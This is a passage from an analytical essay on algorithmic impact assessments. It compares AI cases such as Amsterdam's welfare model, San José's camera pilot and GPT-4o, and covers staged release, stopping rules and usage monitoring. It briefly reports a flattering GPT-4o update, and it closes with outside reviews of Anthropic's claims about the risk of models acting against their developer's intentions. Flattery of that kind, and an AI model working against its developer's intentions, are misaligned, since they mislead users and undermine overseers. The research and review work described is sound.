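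*The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) reports that many San José residents feared the city would use the detections to punish people living in vehicles and tents instead of helping them find housing. They wanted to know whether the purpose was enforcement, public safety or connecting people to services. They also talked about high rents, long shelter waiting lists, and whether the city was doing enough to prevent homelessness. Most of these participants worked for immigrant rights. The city had contacted organisations for homeless people directly.

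Residents had good reason to suspect that a list of lived-in vehicles might be used for enforcement. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, reported that the council had agreed in early 2024 to develop policies banning recreational vehicles (RVs) near schools, restricting the parking of oversized vehicles and creating new tow-away zones. The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 RVs. Residents who knew about these plans could suspect enforcement without any technical knowledge of the system.

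### The front page and the narrower project

In spring 2024, while the assessment was under way, the *Guardian* ran a front-page story in which Todd Feathers described the pilot as "automated surveillance of homelessness" and the first of its kind in the country. *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (Hammon, 2024) relayed the story to city planners within days. The Tech Equity Collaborative, an advocacy group in nearby Oakland, called the pilot dystopian. City staff told the news site SFGate that they would reassess it.

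Young and Kneese found that the article raised many of the same questions as the residents had, but the reactions were very different. In the sessions, people could say both that they wanted safer roads and that they feared enforcement, and the city had time to consider both. Readers of the article learned mainly that San José was using cameras to find homeless people, and that became how the public understood a project that had begun as a way to check parking. This description was partial but accurate, since the software companies were training their models to detect tents and lived-in vehicles.

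After the story, the city dropped lived-in vehicles, encampments and what it called "vehicle blight" from its goals and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the sessions. Arias, of the non-profit US Ignite, describes a project to find obstructions in bicycle lanes and on pavements, so that the city relies less on residents' reports and hundreds of staff hours a month.

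The official explanation does not mention the press. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's status report, gives limited capacity and privacy concerns as the reasons for removing encampment detection. Both explanations may be true, since press coverage can make a privacy concern urgent. Young and Kneese had an incentive to credit their own assessment, so their judgement that the article did more to influence the city deserves some weight.

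Technical results would have given the city another reason to stop looking for lived-in vehicles:

| What the software looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% of real ones detected |
| Rubbish and debris | 88% accuracy |
| Recreational vehicles | 70% accuracy |
| Lived-in vehicles | 12.5% accuracy |
| Vehicles parked over 72 hours | Unreliable: the software lost track of vehicles that moved slightly |

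The figure for lived-in vehicles equals one in eight, so the test may have included very few of them. Even so, a city that sent staff to vehicles on this evidence would probably have bothered many people who did not live in them. The software also failed at the parking task the council had originally asked about.

Narrowing the project did not remove every risk to homeless people. Some people the city consulted worried that the rubbish detector might mistake an encampment for debris. The city no longer tries to detect tents, but its images will still show them, and a crew sent to collect rubbish could find someone's belongings.

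### What affected people foresaw

The advisers in Amsterdam and the residents in San José were mostly forecasting how institutions they knew from experience would act. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had dealt with investigators for decades. In San José, participants connected the cameras to policies that the software's designers had no reason to study. A model's error rates don't include this kind of knowledge, which is easy to collect.

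Forecasts of this type are weaker at predicting how a model will behave. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council opposed the system partly because it might discriminate. She was right that bias would be a problem, but neither the council nor the city's tests predicted that it would be against Dutch nationals.

De Koning thought the committee would have rejected any version of Smart Check because its members feared another scandal. If so, we can learn little from its rejection about whether this version was worse than others. But the committee also gave specific reasons, and the city changed the model because of them, which suggests that the committee's objections reflected more than distrust.

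*Automatically disadvantaged* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain that bear on whether officials could work out these views for themselves. Participants chose between a human decision on benefits after a longer wait, for example eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5% to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. People who received benefits were much more reluctant to choose the AI than those who did not. Non-recipients overestimated how far recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Telling people that they could appeal to a human made little difference.

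The surveys asked members of the public, not officials, for their opinions of an imaginary system. But an official who has never claimed benefits is likely to make a similar mistake, and trying harder may not correct it. Asking recipients directly is the simplest remedy.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* gives another example, from a wellness company, where participants raised the risk that users would become dependent on a wellness chatbot. OpenAI named a similar harm after hearing a few testers' remarks, though participants cannot tell a company how many users such a risk will affect.

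### Both cities on the five checks

| Check | Amsterdam: Smart Check | San José: street cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes: the model, tried on real applications | Yes: the sessions covered the detection of tents and lived-in vehicles |
| Harm | Yes: discrimination and needless investigations | Yes: punishment of homeless people |
| Path | Partly: the right mechanism, but the wrong groups | Mostly: through parking and housing enforcement, though nobody tested this |
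| Size | Yes: fewer flags, 125 people spared debt collection, €2.4 million saved | No |
| Decision | Yes, after the pilot; the earlier objection changed only the inputs | Yes, after the press report |

Amsterdam is the first of these AI cases to pass the size check. The pilot was too short to test the predicted savings, but the journalists' figures contradicted the more basic prediction that the model would flag fewer people and choose them better. Groot Wassink did not have to argue about whether the model had succeeded, because the city had already defined success.

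San José's trial tested less of what mattered to residents. It measured how well software recognised objects in footage, while people in the sessions were worried about what officials would do with the results. Testing that would have required the city to pass real detections to the staff who enforce parking rules or visit encampments. No responsible assessor would recommend this when a vehicle was someone's home, so consultation was the only safe way to look for the harm they feared.

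However, it was a weak way to make the city act. Data & Society concluded that findings like these have influence when outside pressure supports them, and Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior officials and publish early. City staff told them that a public assessment could have answered some of the concerns in the *Guardian* article. It might also have started the controversy earlier, since residents' fears would have been newsworthy.

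Amsterdam's officials stopped their project without waiting for front-page coverage. They remembered the childcare scandal, and Groot Wassink could foresee criticism. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the project as ending while political pressure mounted. The pilot's results gave him grounds for stopping that the Participation Council's letter had not. San José removed the feature before anyone used it for enforcement, so nobody will find out whether the residents were right.

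## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table gathers the grades from the nine AI cases, shortened to a word or two each.

| Case | Scope | Harm | Path | Size | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 misuse (OpenAI) | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Covert election deepfakes | Partly | Yes | Largely wrong | No | Unclear |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Partly | Partly | Weak | No | Partly |
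| Grok's image editing (X) | No | Partly | No | No | None visible |
| Rabbit holes (TikTok) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Some |
| Scam advertising (Meta) | Yes | Yes | Weak | Doubtful | Little |
| Child-protection score (Allegheny) | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Smart Check (Amsterdam) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, after the pilot |
| Street cameras (San José) | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Yes, after the press report |

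Another reader might grade some of these cases a step higher or lower, and the TikTok and Meta rows are provisional. People studied most of the cases because something had gone wrong or the organisation had published an unusual amount, so the table can't show how often assessments succeed in general.

Assessors did best at naming harms. Even X, which has the weakest row in the table, named AI-made abuse images, though it attributed them mostly to others. The table overstates this success because it counts only harms that happened. An assessor who lists thirty dangers will usually have named the right one, and the table ignores the other twenty-nine. Such false alarms can lead to needless restrictions, as OpenAI found when it limited the length of GPT-3's output to hinder propagandists.

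The cases are much weaker on path and size. None gets a plain "yes" for path, though San José's residents came closest because they were predicting the behaviour of a city government they already knew. Only Amsterdam wrote down numbers that a trial could prove wrong. Environmental assessors had the same weakness fifty years ago.

The companies that assessed their risks because the Digital Services Act required it have the weakest records on the decision check. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 voluntarily, and no law required Allegheny County to commission its ethical review. Organisations that volunteer for an assessment probably already care more about the answer, so the comparison does not show that legal duties make assessments worse.

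### Which failures came from reinterpretation

Four failures happened mainly because people reinterpreted the software. Many users had come to see GPT-4o, one version of a model, as a particular companion, and OpenAI underestimated this until it withdrew that version. Some GPT-3 customers used the text generator as a partner in racist role-play. Allegheny's screeners developed their own theories of what the score meant. Forecasters watched for foreign agents with deepfakes, while American campaigns came to treat AI video as an ordinary production tool. In all four cases, the software worked roughly as its makers intended, so more testing of it would not have revealed the problem.

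The other failures had more ordinary causes. X never mentioned Grok in its published reports, so its assessment was too narrow. Nobody had a duty to act on the warning about emotional reliance on GPT-4o. According to the Commission, Meta did too little about the scam advertising it kept reporting. OpenAI did too little about its testers' unease before it released the flattering update of April 2025. Amsterdam made a technical error when it set its threshold badly.

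By this count, organisations could have prevented more than half of the failures without predicting how anyone would come to understand the system. These include the two that spread fastest, Grok's images and the flattering update. Much of the gap between assessments and outcomes is therefore easier to close than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. The four remaining failures are harder to prevent, and simple arithmetic helps explain why.

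### Shares and rates

Suppose that people use a system N times in a week, and that these uses fall into several kinds, such as coding, homework and emotional support. Each kind has a share of the total, s, and a harm rate, r, which is the chance that one use of that kind does harm. Then:

Total harm = N × (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + …)

Tests before release can estimate how often a model answers dangerously in a given kind of conversation. Testers can, for example, hold thousands of emotional conversations with it and count the dangerous answers, even if the public never uses it that way. They cannot measure what share of conversations will be of each kind, because that depends on what people will decide the model is for.

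In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 100 million conversations a week and does harm in 1 of every 10,000 emotional conversations and 1 of every million other conversations.

| | Emotional share 2% | Emotional share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 2 million | 10 million |
| Harms in them | 200 | 1,000 |
| Other conversations | 98 million | 90 million |
| Harms in them | 98 | 90 |
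| Total harms a week | 298 | 1,090 |

The expected harm is almost four times as high, although the model has not changed and every test result is still correct. To get back to 298, the developer would have to cut the harm rate in emotional conversations from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 48,000. Without that cut, doubling the number of conversations would raise the total to 2,180.

The developer could easily miss the problem by testing on typical use. If emotional conversations are 2% of the total, the average harm rate over all conversations is about 3 in a million, so a random sample of 100,000 would contain no harm about three times in four. A developer who tested emotional conversations separately would need only about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm, but someone would first have to think of them as a separate kind.

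Several of the earlier errors were about how common different kinds of uses or cases were. OpenAI misjudged how common spam would be among the misuses of its models, and its tests lagged behind the apparent growth in deeply personal uses of ChatGPT. Amsterdam made a similar mistake when it trained its model on cases unlike ordinary applications.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a similar distinction to interpret harm after release. It compares two periods to determine whether a system has become more harmful or people are simply using it more. In its case study on conversational AI and self-harm, the estimated number of incidents rises between the periods, and a reader who ignored the growth in use might conclude that the systems were becoming riskier. The framework suggests limiting deployment or access if greater use explains most of the rise,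 and working on the mechanism of harm if the harm rate does.

The result depends on what the analyst counts as use. In the invented example, total conversations stay at 100 million, so an analyst who divided harms by that total would conclude that the chatbot had become almost four times as dangerous. Another who divided the emotional harms by emotional conversations would see that the rate had stayed the same and that people had changed what they used the chatbot for.

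The formula treats all harms as equally serious and assumes that the assessor has listed every kind of use, which OpenAI had not done when racist role-play appeared. Reinterpretation can also change a rate, because a careless reply may hurt someone who regards the chatbot as a friend much more than someone who regards it as a search engine. Testers paid to hold emotional conversations are unlikely to have that attachment, so their tests may miss this harm.

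### Predictions that change what they predict

In the cases so far, the shares and rates changed because people did. A model can also change them by influencing the people it was trained to describe. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

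In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. Perdomo and colleagues drop the assumption that the data stay fixed. They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. This gives two different ideas of a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. Its developer could retrain it on the new data and would get the same model back.
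- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that its own use produced.

They show with a biased coin that the two can differ. The same mathematics applies to a bank with two groups of borrowers, using invented numbers. Before the bank uses any model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B repay their loans. The bank forecasts a repayment rate for each group and sets its interest rates accordingly. A forecast above 50% then raises the group's repayment rate, and a forecast below 50% lowers it, by a fifth of the distance between the forecast and 50%.

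| Model | Forecast for A and B | What then happens | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The first model was exactly right about the past but is wrong as soon as the bank uses it. If the bank retrains on the new repayments, it forecasts 74% for group A and sees 74.8%, then forecasts 74.8% and sees almost 75%, and soon reaches the stable model. The optimal model has the smallest average error, even though it is wrong about both groups by nearly 7 percentage points. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, which makes them behave more differently and therefore more predictably. Group B repays least under this model, which is bad for its members, but the definition of "optimal" includes only the bank's forecasting error.

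*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, distinguishes between trying to predict accurately and trying to bring about a particular outcome. A doctor who predicts an illness in time to treat it wants the prediction to turn out wrong. An organisation that judges its model only by accuracy can therefore be pursuing the wrong goal.

Stability can also make a model look better than it is. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains that nobody can use the data a stable model induces to refute the claim that the model is the best, and asks whether predictions that shape the world in this way are valuable. The Allegheny score is open to this doubt because the investigations it prompts can lead to the removals it predicts, so comparing scores with removals will partly confirm the score whatever its merits. The Larimer County trial avoided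 this problem by counting hospital admissions for injuries instead.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under two conditions. The measure of error must be mathematically well behaved (smooth and strongly convex), and a small change in the model must produce a suitably small change in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle. Chatbots make the second condition harder to meet, as the reaction to OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 showed.

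The theory of performative prediction also assumes that D(θ) does not change with time, so the same model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. Reinterpretation violates that assumption. In the chatbot example, the emotional share rose from 2% to 10% while the model stayed the same. The theory explains how people respond to a model, but not how their understanding of an unchanged model drifts over months of use.

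### How people at work adapt to a tool

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describes that drift among employees. David Woods and Sidney Dekker set out a common sequence in *Anticipating the effects of technological change*. Allspaw (2026) applies it to generative AI in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*.

An organisation introduces a powerful but opaque tool into complicated, critical work. Managers and customers soon expect more, so staff have to use the tool, which causes difficulties its designers did not foresee. Staff invent workarounds to keep up. From a distance the work seems to run smoothly, because the workarounds hide the difficulties. Then something unusual happens that the workarounds can't handle, and people who never knew about them blame human error.

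In one of Allspaw's examples, a team uses a language model to draft messages to customers during a breakdown. The drafts are fluent but sometimes promise unrealistic repair times. Staff learn the typical mistakes and keep mental checklists. After several drafts without major trouble, they edit less and their checklists get shorter. One day a false promise goes out, and the organisation concludes that someone should have proofread more carefully.

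In this example the staff stopped seeing the model's output as a draft to check and began to see the task as solved. Each step towards this reinterpretation was reasonable. Allspaw made up his examples to illustrate the sequence, so they are not evidence that it is common. The studies of child-protection hotlines provide some evidence that it is, because experienced screeners worked around the score and newer ones followed it more closely.

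Good results are hard to interpret when staff can compensate for a tool's errors. During Allegheny's software fault, the screeners' judgement limited the damage from wrong scores. An assessor who looked only at outcomes would have credited the tool with some of the screeners' work, and might have advised the county that it needed fewer screeners.

Woods and Dekker also explain why designers find it hard to imagine future work. A new tool could change a job in several ways, and designers picture only some of them. Their picture is vague about what the staff will do all day and can conflict with existing research on how such work goes. People who hold this picture also tend to be overconfident that the tool will have exactly the effects they predict. Allegheny's claim that scores would make screening more consistent was a prediction of this type, and its evaluators found no sign that it had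 come true.

### Would better foresight close the gap?

If assessors can't imagine enough of the ways people will come to use a system, they could ask more people to imagine them. In *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger propose doing this by collecting stories. They criticise assessments for relying on experts, company reports and published research, and they object that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act only require identifying known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

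Participants include developers, ordinary users and members of marginalised groups. They learn what the technology can do, where it fails, how it is developing and what makes a good story. Each then writes a story about the technology's future effects, reflects on the values behind it, and may suggest remedies or judge existing ones. Researchers sort the effects by theme and count them. With a large enough sample, they can test whether people of different backgrounds worry about different things.

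A story needs a character with a reason for doing something, so this method could help with path, which the nine cases handled badly. A participant who had confided in a chatbot might have written about losing it. Kieslich and colleagues admit that the method can be expensive, that it produces no standardised measure, and that the instructions can steer what people write. If forty of two hundred stories mention a harm, that shows how many writers thought of it, not how often it will happen. The paper argues for the method but does not compare any of the stories with later events.

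In *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022) tested whether a crowd thinks of more possible impacts than one person does. They used ratings of 765 algorithms from an online database of algorithms used by American governments. Five paid online workers had rated each algorithm's potential to harm society and explained their answers. The researchers discarded poor explanations, grouped the rest by subject with a topic model, and reduced the resulting topics to 21 themes. One worker raised three themes on average, two together raised five, and five together raised 8.7.

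Some answers traced in detail how an algorithm could lead to harm. For one that helped officials choose which factories to inspect, reviewers pointed out that if it led to unnecessary closures, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance and suffer poor mental health. But the 21 themes include general ones, such as whether the reviewer was positive, and subjects such as the environment. Specific concerns about bias, privacy or harmful results increased by only about 0.3 for each extra reviewer. The crowd also tended to raise effects smaller in scale than those ethicists call transformative, the category closest to reinterpretation. Barnett and Diakopoulos say that a different question might have brought out transformative effects. They also note that the algorithms were already being deployed, and that they could not tell whether adding reviewers improved the answers or only produced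 more of them.

Other researchers have used language models to anticipate harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, collected 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news outlets in 30 countries, of which 17,590 mentioned negative effects. They trained GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, a small open model, on those effects. They compared these with GPT-4 and a version of Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, neither of which was trained on the articles. Given a description of a technology, each model wrote one sentence about a possible harm.

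The small model trained on news gave answers about as coherent, specific, relevant and plausible as GPT-4's. The models that had not seen the news missed whole categories of harm that the trained ones identified. These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones. The test would still be a problem, because the researchers measured coverage against harms that journalists had already written about, so a model can do well without foreseeing anything. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), which reports the same type of comparison, describes such tools as supporting human assessors, not replacing them.

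*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) seems at first to report a real forecasting test. Its system matches a new product with past AI incidents that might happen again. It compares products and incidents on eight features, such as type of technology and field of use, and on how similar their descriptions are. For an email marketing tool, for example, it suggested a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing messages.

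Tang and colleagues trained the system on products and incidents up to October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o judged the system's top suggestion more relevant to the product's risks than that of a simpler text-matching method in 85.3% of cases, almost the same rate as for the earlier products. One researcher also judged relevance for 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. Nobody checked whether the products later caused the harms in question.

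They could have run a stricter test, because their later data contain 1,688 newly documented incidents. They could have looked for incidents that involved the 9,688 earlier products and checked whether the system's warnings for those products were more accurate than chance. Many of the products are probably too obscure for anyone to have documented a failure, but even a few dozen matches would have been informative.

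In the *RiskLens* data, the proportion of new products that the researchers' tool classed as autonomous agents rose from 1% to 18% between the two periods, while simple rule-based products fell from about 25% to 4%. An assessor who expected the earlier mix to continue would have been badly wrong about what companies were about to sell. In a trial of the system, 21 people with AI experience wrote risk plans before and after using it and rated their later plans higher on all 11 measures. The trial had no comparison group, so writing a second draft may account for some of the improvement.

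None of these four studies scored a predicted harm against later events, so they offer no direct evidence that any of the methods makes foresight more accurate. The methods mostly lengthen the list of harms, which is what assessors already did best. Scenario writing is the most promising because it addresses the path events might take. But it doesn't estimate how common each kind of use will be, so a developer with a thousand good scenarios still won't know whether 2% or 10% of conversations will be emotional.

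Skilled human forecasters might estimate a share if asked a precise question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that forecasters can be well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions but poorly calibrated on long-term, vague ones. (When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.) "Will people come to rely on GPT-4o?" is vague, but in August 2024 OpenAI could have asked its own staff a precise question, such as "What share of weekly users will show signs of emotional attachment in October 2025, as measured by this classifier?"

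### What an assessment is for

All this assumes that an assessment should predict. Culhane and Duinker disagreed about whether environmental statements should, and people who write about algorithms disagree in much the same way.

The best argument for judging assessments as predictions is that a company releasing a system is already predicting that the system's harm will be tolerable, whether or not it writes the prediction down. If nobody compares the prediction with the outcome, the company won't get better at judging the next system, and outsiders can't tell careful assessors from careless ones.

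But a successful assessment can make its own forecast look wrong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads governments to act, so that the epidemic is smaller than predicted. An organisation that marked its assessors on accuracy would penalise those whose warnings it had heeded, and would encourage assessors to write only what they could not get wrong, as environmental consultants did. Assessors could reduce both problems by making one estimate for the system as it stands and another with the safeguards in place. The organisation could then test the estimate for the version it released. Amsterdam did roughly this when it predicted fewer flags from the corrected model.

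*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) gives assessments two other purposes: to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects while it is still easy to change, and to record their decisions and reasons so that others can hold them to account and policymakers can learn from the record. Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when a project's effects are hard to measure, and when its builders are best able to estimate them but have too little incentive to do so. Without an assessment, the public then has no way to find out. Most of the companies in these cases fit that description, so an assessment could be worth writing for the record alone.

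Selbst also raises the main objection to his first purpose. Private firms will carry out most assessments themselves, and he expects better design only from those that feel a social obligation, not from those that merely comply. The weak decision grades of X, TikTok and Meta fit this expectation, although three companies are too few to confirm it. He believes the record is valuable whatever the firm's motives. The GPT-4o system card supports this view, since both OpenAI and the states suing it can use the card as evidence. X's reports are a counterexample, because outsiders can't learn much from figures the company has blacked out.

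Metcalf and colleagues raise a more basic question about what the assessor chooses to predict. If an impact is only a stand-in for harm, predicting it accurately helps little when it represents the harm poorly. Their example is the 2018 human rights assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar, which a consulting firm carried out for the company. It found "actual impact" on rights such as security, citing accounts that spread hate speech and might go undetected. More than 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and critics accused Facebook of a key role in the conflict. The assessment did not discuss the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with things Facebook had done or could do to help.

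The firm wrote that assessment after the violence, so it did not have to predict anything. But it followed the standard method, which covers rights in the abstract and leaves out what happened to particular people. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a similar effect in 2024, because it required the company to measure persuasion but did not mention emotional reliance. Metcalf and colleagues add that an assessment creates accountability only if someone outside the company has the power to demand changes. A company that judges its own report can gradually come to define what the law means by a risk. X did something like this when it graded its own safeguards.

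Metcalf and colleagues hold that assessors construct impacts, but also that some constructions are better than others. They write that "constructed" is not the opposite of "real", and they want the measures to stay as close as possible to the harms people experience. Finding out how close a measure is requires comparing it with what happened to people, so their argument depends on evidence about outcomes as much as the case for prediction does. It also adds a reason to let affected people help choose the measure, since San José's software tests did not measure what residents feared.

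Selbst's two purposes justify writing assessments, but not relying on them to decide whether to release something. A regulator who reads an honest, well-reasoned assessment still needs to know how often similar assessors have been right. For AI systems there is hardly any such record, because eight of the nine cases gave no figure that anyone could reliably check.

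## Adaptive alternatives to prediction before release

An assessor who cannot predict whether 2% or 10% of a chatbot's conversations will be emotional can still arrange to measure the share early, while the chatbot has few users and is easy to change. Collingridge recommended decisions like this, which are easy to correct. Developers and agencies have several ways to learn early and adjust, but each can miss harms.

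### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer makes a system available in steps and decides after each one whether to continue. Each step may add users, lift a restriction or, as with GPT-2, offer a larger model. The method helps only if the developer learns something from each step that the previous one left unclear and can still reverse the release, which isn't possible once a model's weights are published.

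The number of users in each stage of a staged release limits which harms it can detect. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected. That chance rises to 63% with 10,000 users and 95% with about 30,000.

The length of a release stage matters as much as the number of users in it. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) point out that harms such as dependence on a companion chatbot build up over months, so tests of single answers before release cannot find them. A three-week stage will miss them too, however many users it includes.

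Early users may also behave differently from later ones. People who agree to try an experimental product know it is experimental, and some habits develop only among a large number of users. A small trial of Grok's image editor would probably have revealed the sexualised images, but not how fast the joke would spread once everyone could see it.

A developer can also run a stage of a release properly but measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering GPT-4o update was a small staged release, and the company took users' approval as a reason to proceed.

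### Trials with a stopping rule

A stopping rule pauses, narrows or ends a deployment if a condition set in advance is met. By the time data arrive, the people in charge have usually spent money and made promises, so they will be tempted to explain away bad results. Agreeing on the condition beforehand makes that harder.

Suppose a city expects a screening model to flag 10% of honest welfare applicants by mistake and would not accept 20%. It could agree to stop the trial if the model wrongly flags at least 30 of the first 200 honest applicants. Under this rule, the city would stop needlessly about 2% of the time if the true rate is 10%, and would stop about 97% of the time if it is 20%. At a true rate of 15%, it would stop slightly more than half the time, so officials who care about that case need a larger trial.

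If officials check a trial's results at ten evenly spaced points and stop at the first result that would be statistically significant on its own, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% for a single check to about 19%. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Amsterdam had a different problem, because it required certainty, which no trial result could have provided.

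Trials are good at measuring error rates within a few weeks or months, but poor at showing how staff will treat a tool after two years. They also can't show anything the organisers did not decide to record.

Organisations can also write rules that barely bind them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies in which twelve AI companies describe how they would handle catastrophic risks. One criterion was a clear commitment to halt development if safeguards proved insufficient. Four companies scored 50% on it and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI, one of the four, had said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

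Commitments can also change. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after that scoring. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A company with competitors has reason to want flexibility, but a stopping rule gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite it once the rule becomes burdensome.

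### Monitoring the mix of uses

A developer can sample conversations every week, use a classifier to sort them by kind of use, and record each kind's share. Tests before release cannot measure these shares.

The share is also sensitive to small changes. In a weekly sample of 100,000 conversations, chance would seldom move a 2% share by more than 0.1 percentage points, so a rise to 2.5% would be obvious within a week. The example chatbot had 298 harms among 100 million conversations, so a sample of that size would usually contain no harmful conversation. Tracking the share therefore gives much earlier warning than counting harms.

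The developer needs access to private conversations, a fixed definition of each kind of conversation, and a baseline from the first weeks of use. A classifier that makes the same mistakes every week can still show a trend. If the developer improves it halfway through, the old and new figures are comparable only if both versions run side by side for a while.

A classifier has no category for a use that nobody has thought of. One built in 2020 would probably have labeled racist role-play on GPT-3 as games or creative writing. Somebody has to read a random sample from every category, including the one for unclassified uses, and check whether the labels still describe what people are doing.

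Other groups require different measures. For caseworkers, the useful measure is how often they override or edit the system's output. Complaints and requests for records give some idea of public suspicion, and banned accounts show some of what adversaries are trying.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as measurements of known risks and adds monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits. This division of work is sensible, but it covers only how the model behaves. A company could do all of it well and still not notice that its users had begun to treat the model as a friend.

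### Incident reports and the need for a denominator

Incident reports are records of harm that users, journalists, companies or officials send to an authority or a public database. They are the best source for rare and unexpected events, because a report can describe how the harm happened. But somebody has to notice the harm, connect it to the AI system and have a reason to report it.

People often misuse AI incident totals by ignoring growth in use and changes in reporting. Stanford's AI Index recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, which Williams and Scurrell take as a sign that deployment is outrunning safety work. But ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 300 million to about 850 million in 2025, so incidents per user may have fallen. Journalists may also have become more interested in reporting incidents.

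*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes a comparison of two periods that can separate these explanations. The analyst first defines the question by stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates both the harm and the exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm.

In its self-harm example, the question covers conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as harmful if the chatbot encourages the person or fails to discourage them.

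| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The framework has four labels. "Escalating" means harm per conversation is rising while exposure grows or holds steady, and "receding" means the reverse. "Concentrating" means fewer people are exposed but the harm to each of them has not improved. This case is "mitigating", because exposure grew while the chatbots became safer per conversation. That label is compatible with 1.6 million more harmful replies in a year, so it should always appear with the totals. By contrast, a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports, found two matching entries in 2024 and twelve in 2025.

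The estimate is rough. Its calculations, which allow for error, gave a 59% chance that "mitigating" is right, a 10% chance that "escalating" is, and a 32% chance that the data are not enough to decide. The harm rates come from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations. Ordinary conversations probably go better, so 60% is likely too high.

More importantly, the analysis assumes that the same share of weekly users, about 0.15% according to OpenAI, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in both years. Exposure in the table therefore grows only because the number of users does. The calculation would miss any increase in people's willingness to confide in chatbots. Dividing by the number of users corrects for growth, but to detect a change in how people understand the system, an analyst needs to measure the share of each kind of use again every period.

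The method works worst for deliberate harm. Attackers don't identify themselves and nobody reports failed attacks, so the cases on cyberattacks and deepfake scams could not be classified.

### Reassessment by outsiders

The assessor's reasoning can also be wrong, and an outsider is more likely to notice the error. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has spent much of 2026 reviewing the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe.

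In a February report, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) then issued an updated review in addition to the original because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August led to two more reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that a model might act against its developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great damage. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their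 own review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

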